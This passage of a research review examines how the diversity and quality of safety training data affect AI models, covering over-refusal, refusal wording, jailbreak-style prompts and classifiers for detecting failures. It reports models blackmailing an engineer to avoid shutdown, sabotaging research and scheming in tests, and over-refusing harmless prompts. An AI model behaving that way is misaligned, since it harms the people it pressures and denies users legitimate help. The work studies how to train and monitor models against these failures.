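| 50 | 2.16 ± 0.06 | 2.13 ± 0.05 |
| 100 | 1.84 ± 0.09 | 1.82 ± 0.20 |
| 150 | 1.48 ± 0.11 | 1.32 ± 0.06 |
| 250 | 0.95 ± 0.09 | 0.88 ± 0.07 |
| 350 | 0.75 ± 0.06 | 0.73 ± 0.04 |
| 500 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.64 ± 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.53 ± 0.02 |

The balanced sets were never worse than the random ones, which is some evidence of a real benefit. But the gap exceeds each margin of error only at 150 and 1,000 examples, and the ranges overlap slightly even there. The number of examples mattered far more than balance. Going from 150 to 250 random examples lowered the score by 0.53. At that rate, balancing a set of 150 helped about as much as adding 30 random examples.

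A second test, with prompts reworded to get past safety training, gave similar results. With 150 examples, the share of unsafe responses was 27.4% for random selection and 23.4% for balanced selection. With 350, the shares were 10.5% and 10.7%.

The effect here can be expected to be small for two reasons. First, random selection already covers most categories, so balancing mainly evens out their shares. A category that makes up 2% of the pool has a 95% chance of appearing among 150 random examples. Second, the pool is small. Two random selections of 1,000 from its 2,483 examples have about 400 in common, and a balanced selection across 14 categories needs about 71 examples from each, which a rare category may not have. A larger pool with rarer categories might show a bigger benefit.

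Pham and colleagues also tried picking the most typical examples in each category, those whose embeddings were closest to the category's average. With 150 examples, this scored 1.23, better than the balanced random draws. With 500 and 1,000 examples, it scored 0.71 and 0.60, worse than purely random selection. Each score comes from a single selection, so the pattern could be chance, but it would fit the idea that a small set should concentrate on typical cases and a larger one should add variety within each category.

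### Categories with few training examples

Kumar and colleagues report a much larger difference between categories. They sorted their training and test prompts by type of harm. The categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data together accounted for 14% of the training prompts but 39% of the test prompts. After standard preference training, the models gave harmful responses to 29.7% of the test prompts in these categories and 16.5% of those in the others.

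Thin coverage may explain the gap, but the experiment can't establish that, because Kumar and colleagues varied how they ordered and staged the training examples, not how many came from each category. Some categories may be harder than others. A classifier could also tell the training prompts from the test prompts almost perfectly, so the two sets differ in more than their mix of categories.

The paper's training method, which moves in stages from easy examples to hard ones, cut the rate of harmful responses to 7.5% in the thinly covered categories and 4.4% in the others. The paper emphasises that the thinly covered categories improved more, by 22.2 percentage points against 12.1. But both rates fell by about three-quarters. The thinly covered categories still had about 1.7 times the others' rate of harmful responses, compared with 1.8 times before, so the method did little to close the relative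 gap.

### A thousand good examples

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) name diversity as their first principle in *STAR-1*, but their main comparison is about quality. They collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a response to each, reasoning from a written safety policy. GPT-4o then scored the responses on safety, use of the relevant policy and soundness of reasoning. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three.

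To reduce these to 1,000 without losing variety, Wang and colleagues calculated a score for each example,

p(source) × p(category),

where each p is that source's or category's current share of the set. They repeatedly removed the example with the highest score, but never one whose source or category had a below-average share. This is a simple way to protect set-level variety after a strict filter. It can't bring back what the filter has already removed, which here was 94% of the requests.

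The table compares training sets on two small DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each figure is the average share of safe responses on four tests. SafeChain is another set of safety examples with written reasoning.

| Training set | Examples | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0 | 35.8% | 45.4% |
| SafeChain, random part | 1,000 | 66.1% | 67.1% |
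| SafeChain, all | 40,000 | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| STAR-1, medium scores | 1,000 | 76.0% | 83.9% |
| STAR-1, high scores | 1,000 | 90.3% | 93.3% |

Using 40 times as many SafeChain examples added 5.2 and 3.5 points. Replacing medium-scoring STAR-1 examples with high-scoring ones added 14.3 and 9.4 points without changing the number of examples. This is good evidence that response quality matters. It provides little evidence about diversity because it doesn't compare a thousand varied examples with a thousand uniform examples of equal quality.

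### Separating diversity from similarity

If adding new kinds of examples helps a model with a kind it has never seen, it may be because one of the added kinds resembles the unseen one, or because learning from many kinds together teaches the model something more general. Developers who worry about unforeseen failures hope for the general effect, since they can't count on having included something similar.

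Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They trained safety classifiers, which read a conversation and estimate whether it is unsafe. The basic training set has 85,164 conversations and leaves out seven types of failure:

- responses to jailbreaks
- false claims about tool calls that failed or tools that don't exist
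- hidden tool use
- insecure code
- scheming, in which the assistant notices it is being tested and hides a long-term plan
- extreme sycophancy
- attempts to control the user

They set each classifier's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations. A classifier with 9 billion parameters, trained only on the basic set, caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the familiar kind. Its results on the missing types ranged from 82.7% for attempts to control the user down to 0.6% for false claims about tools and none of the insecure code. The average over the seven was 31%. (The paper's own average of 38.8% includes the familiar kind.)

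To measure the effect of diversity on one type, say scheming, Feng and colleagues compared two arrangements:

1. They trained six classifiers, each on the basic set plus one of the other six types, and counted a scheming conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it.
2. They trained a single classifier on the basic set plus all six other types.

If examples of hidden tool use resemble scheming, they help in both arrangements, because one of the six separate classifiers was trained on them. Only the single classifier can gain from learning about several types at once. If it catches clearly more than the six separate classifiers, similarity between two types can't be the whole explanation.

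The two arrangements caught about the same share on most types, but the single classifier did much better on some, such as hidden tool use and scheming. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on diverse training data alone to catch unforeseen failures.

The comparison is somewhat biased against diversity. Six classifiers that each wrongly flag 1% of safe conversations could together wrongly flag up to 6%, while the single classifier is limited to 1%. The real rate is probably well below 6%, because the six share most of their training data. In a related test, five classifiers trained on identical data gave highly correlated scores. Still, a comparison at the same overall false-alarm rate might show that diversity helps on more types.

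There is also a bias in the other direction, since the single classifier may have gained partly from having more unusual examples to learn from. The six added types contain about 8,000 to 9,700 conversations in total, depending on which type is left out, while each type alone contains 583 to 2,203.

The results for these classifiers also may not apply to models fine-tuned to refuse. A fine-tuned model has to choose what to write, rather than just recognise a bad conversation after it has happened, and learning to refuse can make it refuse harmless requests too. The experiment also varies the kinds of misbehaviour by the assistant, which is different from varying the topics or wording of users' requests.

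Adding a few examples can fill a gap in the training data, but only if the developer has noticed the gap. Feng and colleagues also tested a detector that uses the classifier's internal activity to flag conversations unlike the training data. Together, the detector and classifier wrongly flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. Adding 20 harmless Swahili examples to the detector's training data reduced this to 7.6%, while the average share of failures caught stayed at 44.8%.

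### How far one kind of example covers another

Whether variety is worth the effort may depend on what the model has to learn. Checkervarty (2026) studied this in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* using probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity without changing the model. The probes had to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could injure someone, and replies that follow the user's instruction. The test data for each task contained four to six kinds of conversation. For instruction following, each kind involved a different way of failing, such as an unjustified refusal or a contradiction of a document the user had supplied.

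Four language models wrote the training conversations. Checkervarty trained probes on between 10 and 590 of them and fitted a curve to the results:

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)⁻ᵏ).

Here A(n) is the probe's accuracy after n examples, L is its starting accuracy, U is the accuracy that the curve approaches, and k sets how sharply the curve rises. The parameter m is the number of examples the probe needs to make half of its eventual gain.

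The main test compares two values of m for the same kind of conversation, one from training only on that kind and one from training on a mixture of all kinds. If the other kinds help as much as that kind does, the ratio of the two values is 1. If the other kinds don't help at all, only one in six examples in a six-kind mixture is useful, so the ratio is about 6.

The table gives the medians for generated data. Accuracy in the last row is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect probe would give 1.

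| | High-stakes situations | Harmful replies | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of conversation | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Examples for half the gain, same kind only | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Ratio of mixed to same-kind examples | about 1 | about 2 | about 5 |
| Share of the gain without that kind | 95% | 90% | about 67% |
| Accuracy on the other kinds after training on one | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

In all three cases, a model needs about the same small number of examples to learn a single kind of conversation. The cases differ in how much training on one kind helps with the others. For high-stakes situations, training on one kind is nearly enough to cover the rest, so including all four adds little. For instruction following, the data has to include every kind, and cutting the set from 590 examples to 80 lowered accuracy by up to 0.21.

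The order was the same when Checkervarty used conversations from existing datasets, but training on some kinds improved accuracy on the others less. Accuracy on the other kinds fell to 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59. Tests on generated data alone may therefore overstate how well a narrow training set works, perhaps because examples from one generator are more alike than real conversations.

A developer of safety data could use the same method. For the example specification, the developer would train a model on fraud alone, test it on the other seven topics, and then repeat this for each topic. Where training on one topic carries over to others, the developer can save money by writing fewer kinds of example, but topics it doesn't carry over to need their own. The results for probes may not hold for fine-tuning, because a probe only has to find information that a model already has, while safety fine-tuning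 has to change what the model does with it.

### When filling a gap does harm

All of this assumes that the added examples have correct target responses. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection*, analyse what happens when they don't, using a linear model that learns from both real and synthetic examples. They divide the inputs into independent directions, each of which is a combination of features. Under some simplifying assumptions, the value of the synthetic data in one direction is

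w · [ σ² · μ/(1+μ) − τ² · μ/(1+μ)² − η² · (μ/(1+μ))² ].

Here w is how much the direction matters for the task, and μ is how much information the synthetic examples add relative to the real ones. σ² is the random error in the real labels, τ² is the extra random error in the synthetic labels, and η² is their systematic error. The first term is the benefit of better coverage, which has diminishing returns. The other terms are the harm from wrong labels.

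If the synthetic labels have no extra error, adding more synthetic data always helps. When σ² = 1, τ² = 0 and η² = 2, the value is greatest at μ = 1/3, where the synthetic data add a third as much information as the real data. The benefit falls to zero at μ = 1, and beyond that the synthetic data do harm. More coverage in a direction can therefore help up to a point and do harm after it.

Another of their results is more of a problem for safety data. If the real data contain nothing in some direction, no analysis of the synthetic labels can distinguish the right answer from a systematic error. Developers most want to fill these gaps, so a developer who adds a new kind of example should have people check some of those examples.

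Ba and colleagues turned the theory into a selection method that uses a small set of trusted examples. The method first keeps synthetic examples likely to improve results on the trusted set, then chooses among them for coverage. Across a range of set sizes, fine-tuning a small mathematics model on solutions selected this way gave better results on school-level word problems than using other selection methods. This is encouraging, but trusted labels are much harder to agree on for borderline requests than for mathematics problems, which have one right answer.

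### What else could explain the differences

A more varied training set is often also larger, as in the experiments with handwritten digits. Pham and colleagues compare sets of equal size, so size cannot explain any difference in their results.

Quality is harder to control. The gap of 9 to 14 points between medium-scoring and high-scoring examples in STAR-1 suggests that a moderate difference in quality could hide an effect of diversity or be mistaken for one. The risk is greatest when the varied set includes unusual combinations, because the writer is more likely to get those wrong.

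A varied training set may also do well because it is more similar to the test set. Pham and colleagues sorted their training examples into categories taken from the same work that produced their 700 test prompts. Balancing those categories may therefore have made the training data more like the test data, and a developer whose users ask mostly about one kind of harm might see no benefit. Feng and colleagues reduced this problem by testing on a kind of example that was in none of the training sets.

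Finally, a model that refuses too much can look safe on a test that uses only harmful prompts. Bianchi and colleagues built the scoring model that Pham and colleagues used. They trained it only on conversations in which people tried to get harmful responses, and they warn that it often rates helpful answers as harmful. A training set could therefore lower the harm score just by making the model refuse more. Pham and colleagues measured over-refusal separately and found that it rose with the number of safety examples. In Bianchi and colleagues' experiments, the model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave over-cautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless prompts.

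STAR-1 has the same problem. Two models trained on it gave safe responses 94.0% of the time on average, but they also refused 31.1% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Adding harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones to the training data reduced over-refusal to 21.9%, but it also lowered the rate of safe responses to 90.3%. Kumar and colleagues' models almost never refused harmless prompts, so blanket refusal can't explain their low rates of harmful responses.

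A cleaner experiment would use two sets of 1,000 examples from the same writer, one spread over seven topics and the other over two. Both sets would have the same shares of refusals and full answers, and human reviewers would confirm that the two sets had similar error rates. The researchers would train a model on each set and test both on harmful and harmless requests about an eighth topic. They would then repeat the experiment with other choices of topics, in case the two-topic set happened to resemble the eighth topic. None of the experiments above does all of this.

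## Training experiments that vary the responses and the near-miss examples

Fine-tuning trains a model to predict only the words of the response. If every response in a set is the same sentence, the model can learn to produce it without using the prompt, however varied the prompts are. Adding ordinary instructions to the training mixture means the model must distinguish the prompts that get the sentence from those that don't, but it may do so using only a few alarming words. Some experiments therefore keep the prompts fixed and change the responses, or add harmless prompts that contain the same alarming words.

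### One refusal, ten refusals or ten styles

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on the same harmful prompts with four sets of responses:

1. the sentence "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" every time
2. one of ten such sentences, chosen at random
3. natural safe responses from Qwen3-8B
4. the responses from the third set, rewritten in ten styles such as playful, poetic and technical

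They then fine-tuned each model further, either on harmful responses or on ordinary instructions, to see how quickly it lost its safety. Models trained on more varied responses became safer in the first stage. In the second stage, models trained on narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when the models started out equally safe and the new data was unrelated to safety. This matters because many users fine-tune released models for their own tasks.

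Their explanation is easiest to follow for one-word responses, assuming that learning one word doesn't affect the others. Let S be the probability that the model responds safely. A small training step then changes S in proportion to

S(1 − S) · [ Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)pᵢ − S·Σaᵢ² + (1 − S)·Σbᵢ² ].

Here aᵢ is the probability of response i when the model responds safely, bᵢ is its probability when the model responds unsafely, and pᵢ is its share of the training data. The first sum is the effect of the training data. The other two terms are a "rebound" that depends only on the model's current state. Σaᵢ² measures how narrow the model's range of safe responses is, and equals 1 if the model has only one safe response and 0.1 if it has ten equally likely ones. The full theory applies the same idea to every token and weights the sums by how much learning one token in one context affects another.

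Suppose S is 0.9, the new data contain none of the model's safe or unsafe responses, and the unsafe responses are so varied that Σbᵢ² is close to zero. The bracket is then −0.9 for a model with one refusal and −0.09 for a model with ten, so the first model initially loses its safety ten times as fast.

The formula explains the first stage less well. Once the model's safe responses match the training data, the bracket becomes (1 − S)(Σaᵢ² + Σbᵢ²), which stays positive until S reaches 1 and is larger for narrower data. In this simple case, training on a single refusal should therefore make the model safe faster and just as completely. Huang and colleagues attribute the lower safety of models trained on the narrow sets to the rebound, but that effect would have to come from interactions between tokens, which the simple case leaves out.

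Content is another possible cause. The first two sets give no reasons for refusing, so moving from ten refusals to natural responses changes both variety and content. Content is less of a problem when comparing one refusal with ten, or natural responses with ten styles. The experiment didn't measure over-refusal. The researchers ranked the sets by how they were made because calculating narrowness is impractical for models of this size.

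Variety did not always help. In a related experiment, the researchers first tried human-written safe responses that varied in style and quality. The models learned these poorly and reached inconsistent levels of safety, so the researchers replaced the human-written responses with ones from a single model.

### Refusal sentences and reasons

Kim and Kim separated the wording of a refusal from its content. They took 256 harmful prompts from Bianchi and colleagues' data and had a larger model rewrite each response as a refusal sentence followed by reasons. They then removed, moved or replaced parts of the rewritten responses and trained models on each version together with 1,024 ordinary instructions. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B then answered two kinds of prompts: harmful ones from two tests, and harmless ones containing alarming words from two other tests.

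| Form of the refusals | Harmful: AdvBench | Harmful: MaliciousInstruct | Harmless: XSTest | Harmless: OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then reasons | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Reasons, then refusal sentence | 2% | 4% | 60% | 54% |
| Refusal sentence only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Reasons only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Reasons only, naming the requested action | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |
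| Reasons only, in general terms | 3% | 2% | 66% | 60% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 2% | 4% | 44% | 46% |
| One of 15 refusal sentences, then reasons | 2% | 2% | 55% | 55% |

Removing the refusal sentence raised the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered from 39% to 71%. But "Thank you for asking!" did nearly as much damage, although it isn't a refusal. The main problem therefore seems to be a fixed opening that distinguishes the safety examples from the rest. The model probably learns to write that opening whenever a prompt contains an alarming word, and then continues with reasons against the request. Using 15 different opening sentences recovered half of the loss on XSTest and about three-quarters on OKTest.

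Kim and Kim tested the role of alarming words by putting the refusal sentence only in responses to prompts with one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless prompts containing it, down from 88% when no response included the sentence. For "money", the share answered fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the chosen word was any of the other four, so most of that drop has another cause. Each figure comes from only 50 prompts, and the smallest drop, for "kill", is a difference of three prompts.

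Removing the sentence reduced safety slightly. Mistral-7B answered 1% and 0% of the harmful prompts in the two tests when trained on the standard form, and 6% and 8% when trained on reasons that named the requested action. On four tests with prompts designed to get past safety training, both models did about as well with reasons alone as with the standard form. The benefit for harmless prompts also appeared without any fine-tuning. With a few example conversations in its prompt instead, Llama answered 81% of the XSTest prompts when the examples gave only reasons and 52% when they used the standard form.

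"Every refusal gives a reason" is a hard constraint, and the example specification already has a response type for it. These results suggest that it is too weak. The standard form satisfies it but caused more over-refusal in Llama than the refusal sentence with no reasons at all. Two further constraints would fit the evidence better:

- No refusal opens with a stock phrase. A program can check this against a list.
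- The reasons name the requested action. A program can look for words shared with the prompt, but only a person or model can judge whether the reasons make sense.

The first of these can conflict with the verifier. A model trained on reasons alone responded to a question about blowing up a house by calling the act illegal and dangerous, without saying "I can't". A verifier that searches for refusal phrases would reject this response, so a pipeline that relied on that verifier would keep only stock refusals.

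### What a count of distinct responses misses

A difference in content can easily look like an effect of variety. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless prompts, reworded so that the model tended to refuse them. They did this with three sets of target responses and tested each resulting model on 200 other harmless instructions.

| Target responses | Distinct responses | Harmless instructions refused |
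|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 3.0% |
| Helpful answers | 1,000 | 3.5% |
| Mixed refusals | 154 | 66.5% |
| One fixed refusal | 1 | 100% |

Over-refusal falls as the number of distinct responses rises, but the first set contains answers and the other two contain refusals. Wang and colleagues point out that the comparison can't separate the effect of the number of distinct responses from the effect of their type. None of the prompts in the refusal sets had a helpful answer, so a model could fit those sets by refusing everything. The model trained on the fixed refusal repeated it word for word in response to every test prompt.

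The two refusal sets differ less in variety than the mixed set's 154 distinct refusals suggest, because the mixed set uses the fixed sentence for 723 of its 1,000 prompts. If pᵢ is the share of each response, Σpᵢ² is at least 0.723² = 0.52. By this measure, the mixed set is less varied than a set of two refusals used equally, which would give 0.5, and much less varied than a set of ten, which would give 0.1. The trained model wrote the fixed sentence in response to 60.5% of the harmless instructions.

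A better set-level target is a cap on each response template's share of the set. If the cap is c, then Σpᵢ² can't be more than c, because each template's share pᵢ is at most c and the shares sum to 1. A cap of 2% therefore guarantees at least as much variety, by this measure, as 50 equally common templates.

The cap on a template's share should apply to the refusals alone, because a sentence that opened every refusal in Kim and Kim's data would appear in only 20% of the whole set. The cap probably also has to be low, since their 15 refusal sentences still caused over-refusal, and each would make up only about 7% of refusals if used equally. A developer has to define a template, for instance as the first five words of a response, and recalculate the shares after filtering.

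### The case against relying on varied data

Liu and colleagues doubt that more varied data would help much. They argue that a refusal has to be direct, unambiguous and legally defensible, which leaves few ways to word it, so models will get uniform responses even when the prompts vary. They recommend changing the training objective instead.

They support this with a new training objective but did not test more varied refusals. Their method adds to the loss a term that depends on how the model's internal activity varies across examples. A version of Llama-3.2-1B trained with this term answered 86% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 51% for one trained on the same data mixture without it. It also scored higher on all four safety tests. Repetitive data therefore doesn't have to cause that much over-refusal. It is less clear why the method works, because the abstract describes the term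 as a penalty on concentrating the variation in a few directions, while the formula rewards that concentration.

Kim and Kim found that fifteen wordings worked better than one, and that giving reasons without a refusal sentence worked better still. These results are evidence against the claim that varied data can do little. A response can be clear because it explains what is wrong with the request, and these explanations vary from request to request.

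A target for variety also depends on how variety is measured. Of the three safety sets that Liu and colleagues compare, WildJailbreak has the smallest share of distinct two-word sequences. For three-word sequences, the safety part of the Tülu 3 mixture has the smallest share, 0.312 compared with 0.408 for WildJailbreak.

### Harmful or harmless, direct or disguised

Jiang, Rao and colleagues released WildJailbreak in 2024 with *WildTeaming at Scale*. The dataset contains about 262,000 prompts with responses, most of them machine-written. Each prompt is harmful or harmless, and either direct or disguised, meaning reworded to resemble attempts to get past a model's safety training. The dataset includes all four combinations and is better known for these contrasts than for its responses.

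If every disguised prompt in the set were harmful, a model could learn to refuse anything that looked disguised. Including disguised harmless prompts prevents this shortcut. The sycophancy data of Wei and colleagues allowed a similar one, because a model could infer many of the answers from the word "not".

Pairwise coverage of the two attributes is the simplest way to write this as a set-level target, but it is not enough. If 95% of disguised prompts and 50% of direct ones are harmful, the set covers all four combinations, but disguise is still a strong clue that a prompt is harmful. A stricter target would require about the same share of direct and disguised prompts to be harmful.

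Jiang and colleagues tested the design by fine-tuning models based on Llama 2 on data with some parts left out. Models trained only on direct prompts remained more vulnerable to disguised ones, and models trained without the harmless prompts refused harmless requests more often. The full set gave the best balance between resisting harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. Each contrast was therefore useful for models of that generation, which were much weaker than current ones.

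### A partner for every harmful plan

WildJailbreak balances whole groups of prompts. A developer could set a stricter rule that every harmful plan must have a benign partner. This rule is a set-level target because deleting a partner breaks it. It becomes a hard constraint if the sampler draws pairs and the verifier accepts or rejects both halves together.

In the example specification, the two plans in a pair would have the same topic, framing, language and setting but different intents and responses. There are 8 × 4 × 11 = 352 combinations of the shared attributes. Each combination allows one benign plan and two harmful plans, one with a refusal and one with safe partial help. Pairing the benign plan with each harmful plan gives 704 possible pairs. If pairs are drawn uniformly, half of the examples are harmful, compared with two-thirds if single plans are drawn uniformly. Each benign plan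 is also twice as likely to appear as each harmful one.

Rejecting whole pairs can discard much of the data. The experts judged 91% of the harmful labels and 65% of the benign labels on Neuwinger and colleagues' prompts to be right. At those rates, if the errors are independent, both labels are right in only 59% of pairs. Keeping the correctly labeled prompt from a failed pair would save work, but it would break the rule of rejecting whole pairs, and most of the prompts kept this way would be harmful ones.

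Two prompts with matching plans could also differ in everything else. For example, both could be about fraud and framed as fiction but have nothing else in common, so a model might still tell the harmful one from the harmless one by an easy clue. A program can require the two texts to share most of their words, but a person or model has to judge whether one is harmful and the other is not. Developers probably need such pairs for every topic, since López-Ávila and colleagues' near-miss pairs had little effect on subjects the pairs didn't cover.

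### Why correct labels may not be enough

Later datasets focus on harmless prompts that look harmful. FalseReject, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues released in 2025, has about 16,000 such prompts in 44 categories. Its responses reason explicitly about why a request is safe. Requiring this reasoning in every such response would be the counterpart of requiring a reason for every refusal. The researchers found that fine-tuning on the dataset substantially reduced over-refusal without making models less safe. The benefit varied by model in Son and colleagues' experiments, where safety training with FalseReject more than halved over-refusal in Llama-3-8B but barely reduced it in Gemma-2-9B.

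Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) also got uneven results in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned chat models on 200 harmful prompts with refusals, 200 ordinary prompts with answers, and 100 harmless but alarming prompts with answers. The table shows the share of harmless but alarming test prompts that two of the models answered. GOAL is the researchers' own training method, applied to the same data.

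| Test | Gemma-7B: before | Plain fine-tuning | GOAL | Llama-2-7B: before | Plain fine-tuning | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 70% | 81% | 92% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 62% | 58% | 70% | 26% | 66% | 77% |
| PHTest | 86% | 85% | 91% | 55% | 91% | 95% |
| OKTest | 64% | 75% | 87% | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| CoCoNot | 77% | 81% | 88% | 72% | 88% | 90% |

Plain fine-tuning improved Llama's results on every test, but Gemma got slightly worse on two of the five. Those two tests come from sources that also supplied training prompts, so the decline can't be due to unfamiliar prompts.

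Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining over-refusal to how examples combine during training. They found that harmful prompts paired with refusals push the model's weights in similar directions, so their effects add up, while harmless prompts push in more scattered directions. For an alarming but harmless prompt, the combined push is closer to the one that would teach the model to refuse than to the one that teaches the correct answer, so the accumulated effect of the refusals can outweigh a correct label.

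GOAL finds the ten directions that account for most of the updates from harmful prompts, and removes those directions from the updates for harmless prompts that sound alarming. It leaves the updates from harmful prompts unchanged. It also trains the model to represent the two kinds of prompt differently. GOAL scored at least as well as plain fine-tuning on both safety tests in all three models.

A check on 200 new alarming prompts per model partly supports this explanation. The researchers had proved that a refusal update makes a model favour refusing a harmless prompt if a certain condition holds. The condition held for 70% to 84% of the prompts, depending on the model and the stage of training. But the predicted changes correlated only weakly with the actual ones (0.24 to 0.37), so other causes must also matter.

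The main comparison doesn't show how much the 100 alarming prompts contributed, because it includes no model trained without them. The set also has only one alarming prompt for every two harmful ones, half of what the partner rule would require. Chen and colleagues suggest that the harmful examples push the model in similar directions because refusals are repetitive, but they did not vary the wording of the refusals. If they are right, a cap on refusal templates would also make the near-miss examples more effective.

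## Evidence from the training of deployed models

The developers of the most widely used models don't release their safety data, so outsiders have to rely on what these developers publish about their methods and about experiments on versions of their models. These accounts are useful because most other training experiments use much smaller models.

Fine-tuning data strongly affects the safety of at least one family of released models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The production and fine-tuned-only versions scored about the same on tests of misaligned decisions, over-refusal and cheating at programming tasks. The paper doesn't claim that this holds for other developers' models.

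### Ten thousand correct examples

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers, including its own Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this, and in *Teaching Claude Why* they attributed the behavior to a gap in the safety data. Almost all of that data was ordinary chat, while in the tests the model acted on its own and used tools.

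The tests are "honeypots", scenarios that give the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it. Kutasov and colleagues averaged the results of three honeypots, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time.

Fine-tuning on examples of an assistant resisting temptations like those in the tests lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the tests, and a language model discarded the conversations in which the assistant gave in. About 10,000 conversations, or 30 million tokens, passed this check and were used for training.

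Next, the researchers had Claude write its responses with added instructions in the system prompt, then removed the instructions before training. The most effective instructions were to be open about the model's uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue against unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans. With these instructions, the model discussed its values more often instead of only avoiding the chance to misbehave. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set of 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

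Both versions used the same kind of scenario and the same rule about actions, so the content of the responses most likely caused the difference. Cutting every set to 8,000 conversations gave similar results, which rules out size as the cause.

### Why a rule about actions was too weak

A response can obey a rule against sabotage for many reasons, such as the model judging sabotage to be wrong or being busy with another task. In one excerpt from the weaker set, an assistant that manages ship repairs describes at length how a rival system endangers vessels, then declines in one sentence to sabotage it. A model trained on such a response mostly learns to imitate words that have little to do with the refusal.

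Filtered data also keeps other habits of the model that wrote it. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* describes fine-tuning Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with responses from different models. Training on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a model that blackmailed in a version of the honeypot test, while training on other models' responses to the same prompts largely did not.

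The researchers then picked out the 540 prompts with at least one response that involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's responses to these prompts with other models' responses stopped the blackmail, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The researchers suspect that the trained model still learns a general tendency to play a role from the remaining data, but they could not identify which examples were responsible.

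The same thing may have happened with Anthropic's first set. Claude wrote the responses, and the filter could remove those with the worst actions but not change Claude's reasoning in the rest. Adding instructions to the system prompt did change that reasoning.

### Advice instead of temptation

Training on scenarios that resemble a test makes the test less informative, because the model may learn to handle only that kind of scenario. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a set of scenarios in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, suggests faster ways to get approval and recommends that operations staff and executives share the decision.

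The pipeline has six steps:

1. Split Claude's constitution into sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem with moderately high stakes.
3. Have Claude draft a prompt for each scenario.
4. Have Claude review the prompt and improve it.
5. Have Claude write a response, with a system prompt that encourages it to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the response to fit it better.

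The table shows the average rate of misaligned behaviour on the three honeypots.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Honeypots, filtered by action | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| Honeypots, with ethical reasoning, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice, all six steps | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without step 4 | about 3 million | 2% |
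| Advice, without step 6 | about 3 million | 19% |

The advice set matched the honeypot set with 1/28 of the tokens. Skipping the prompt review made no clear difference, but skipping the final rewrite removed nearly all the benefit. Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote the data and was trained on it, so the improvement can't have come from imitating a stronger model.

The model trained on advice also did best on overall misaligned behaviour, ahead of both honeypot-trained models, in an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many more situations. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

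### Quality, distance or diversity

The evidence is strongest for the effect of response quality. Rewriting the responses to the advice prompts lowered the rate from 19% to about 1%, and better responses to honeypots lowered it from 15% to 3%. Kim and Kim found that reasons make better training targets than refusal sentences, which also supports this, although their finding concerns over-refusal.

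"Quality" is still a vague explanation. Step 5 already uses a system prompt to encourage better reasoning, much like the method that lowered the rate to 3% on the honeypot set, but that method alone left the rate at 19% on the advice set. Perhaps 3 million tokens were too few, or moderately good responses help only in scenarios close to the training data. Applying the final rewrite to the honeypot responses, and training on equal numbers of tokens from each set, would help distinguish these possibilities.

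The same experiment would also test whether training data works better when it is less similar to the evaluation. The advice and honeypot sets differ in their topics, their size, who faces the dilemma and how Claude revised the responses, so comparing them doesn't show that the advice set's lower similarity to the evaluation caused the improvement. That lower similarity does make the advice set's low score more convincing as a sign of general improvement.

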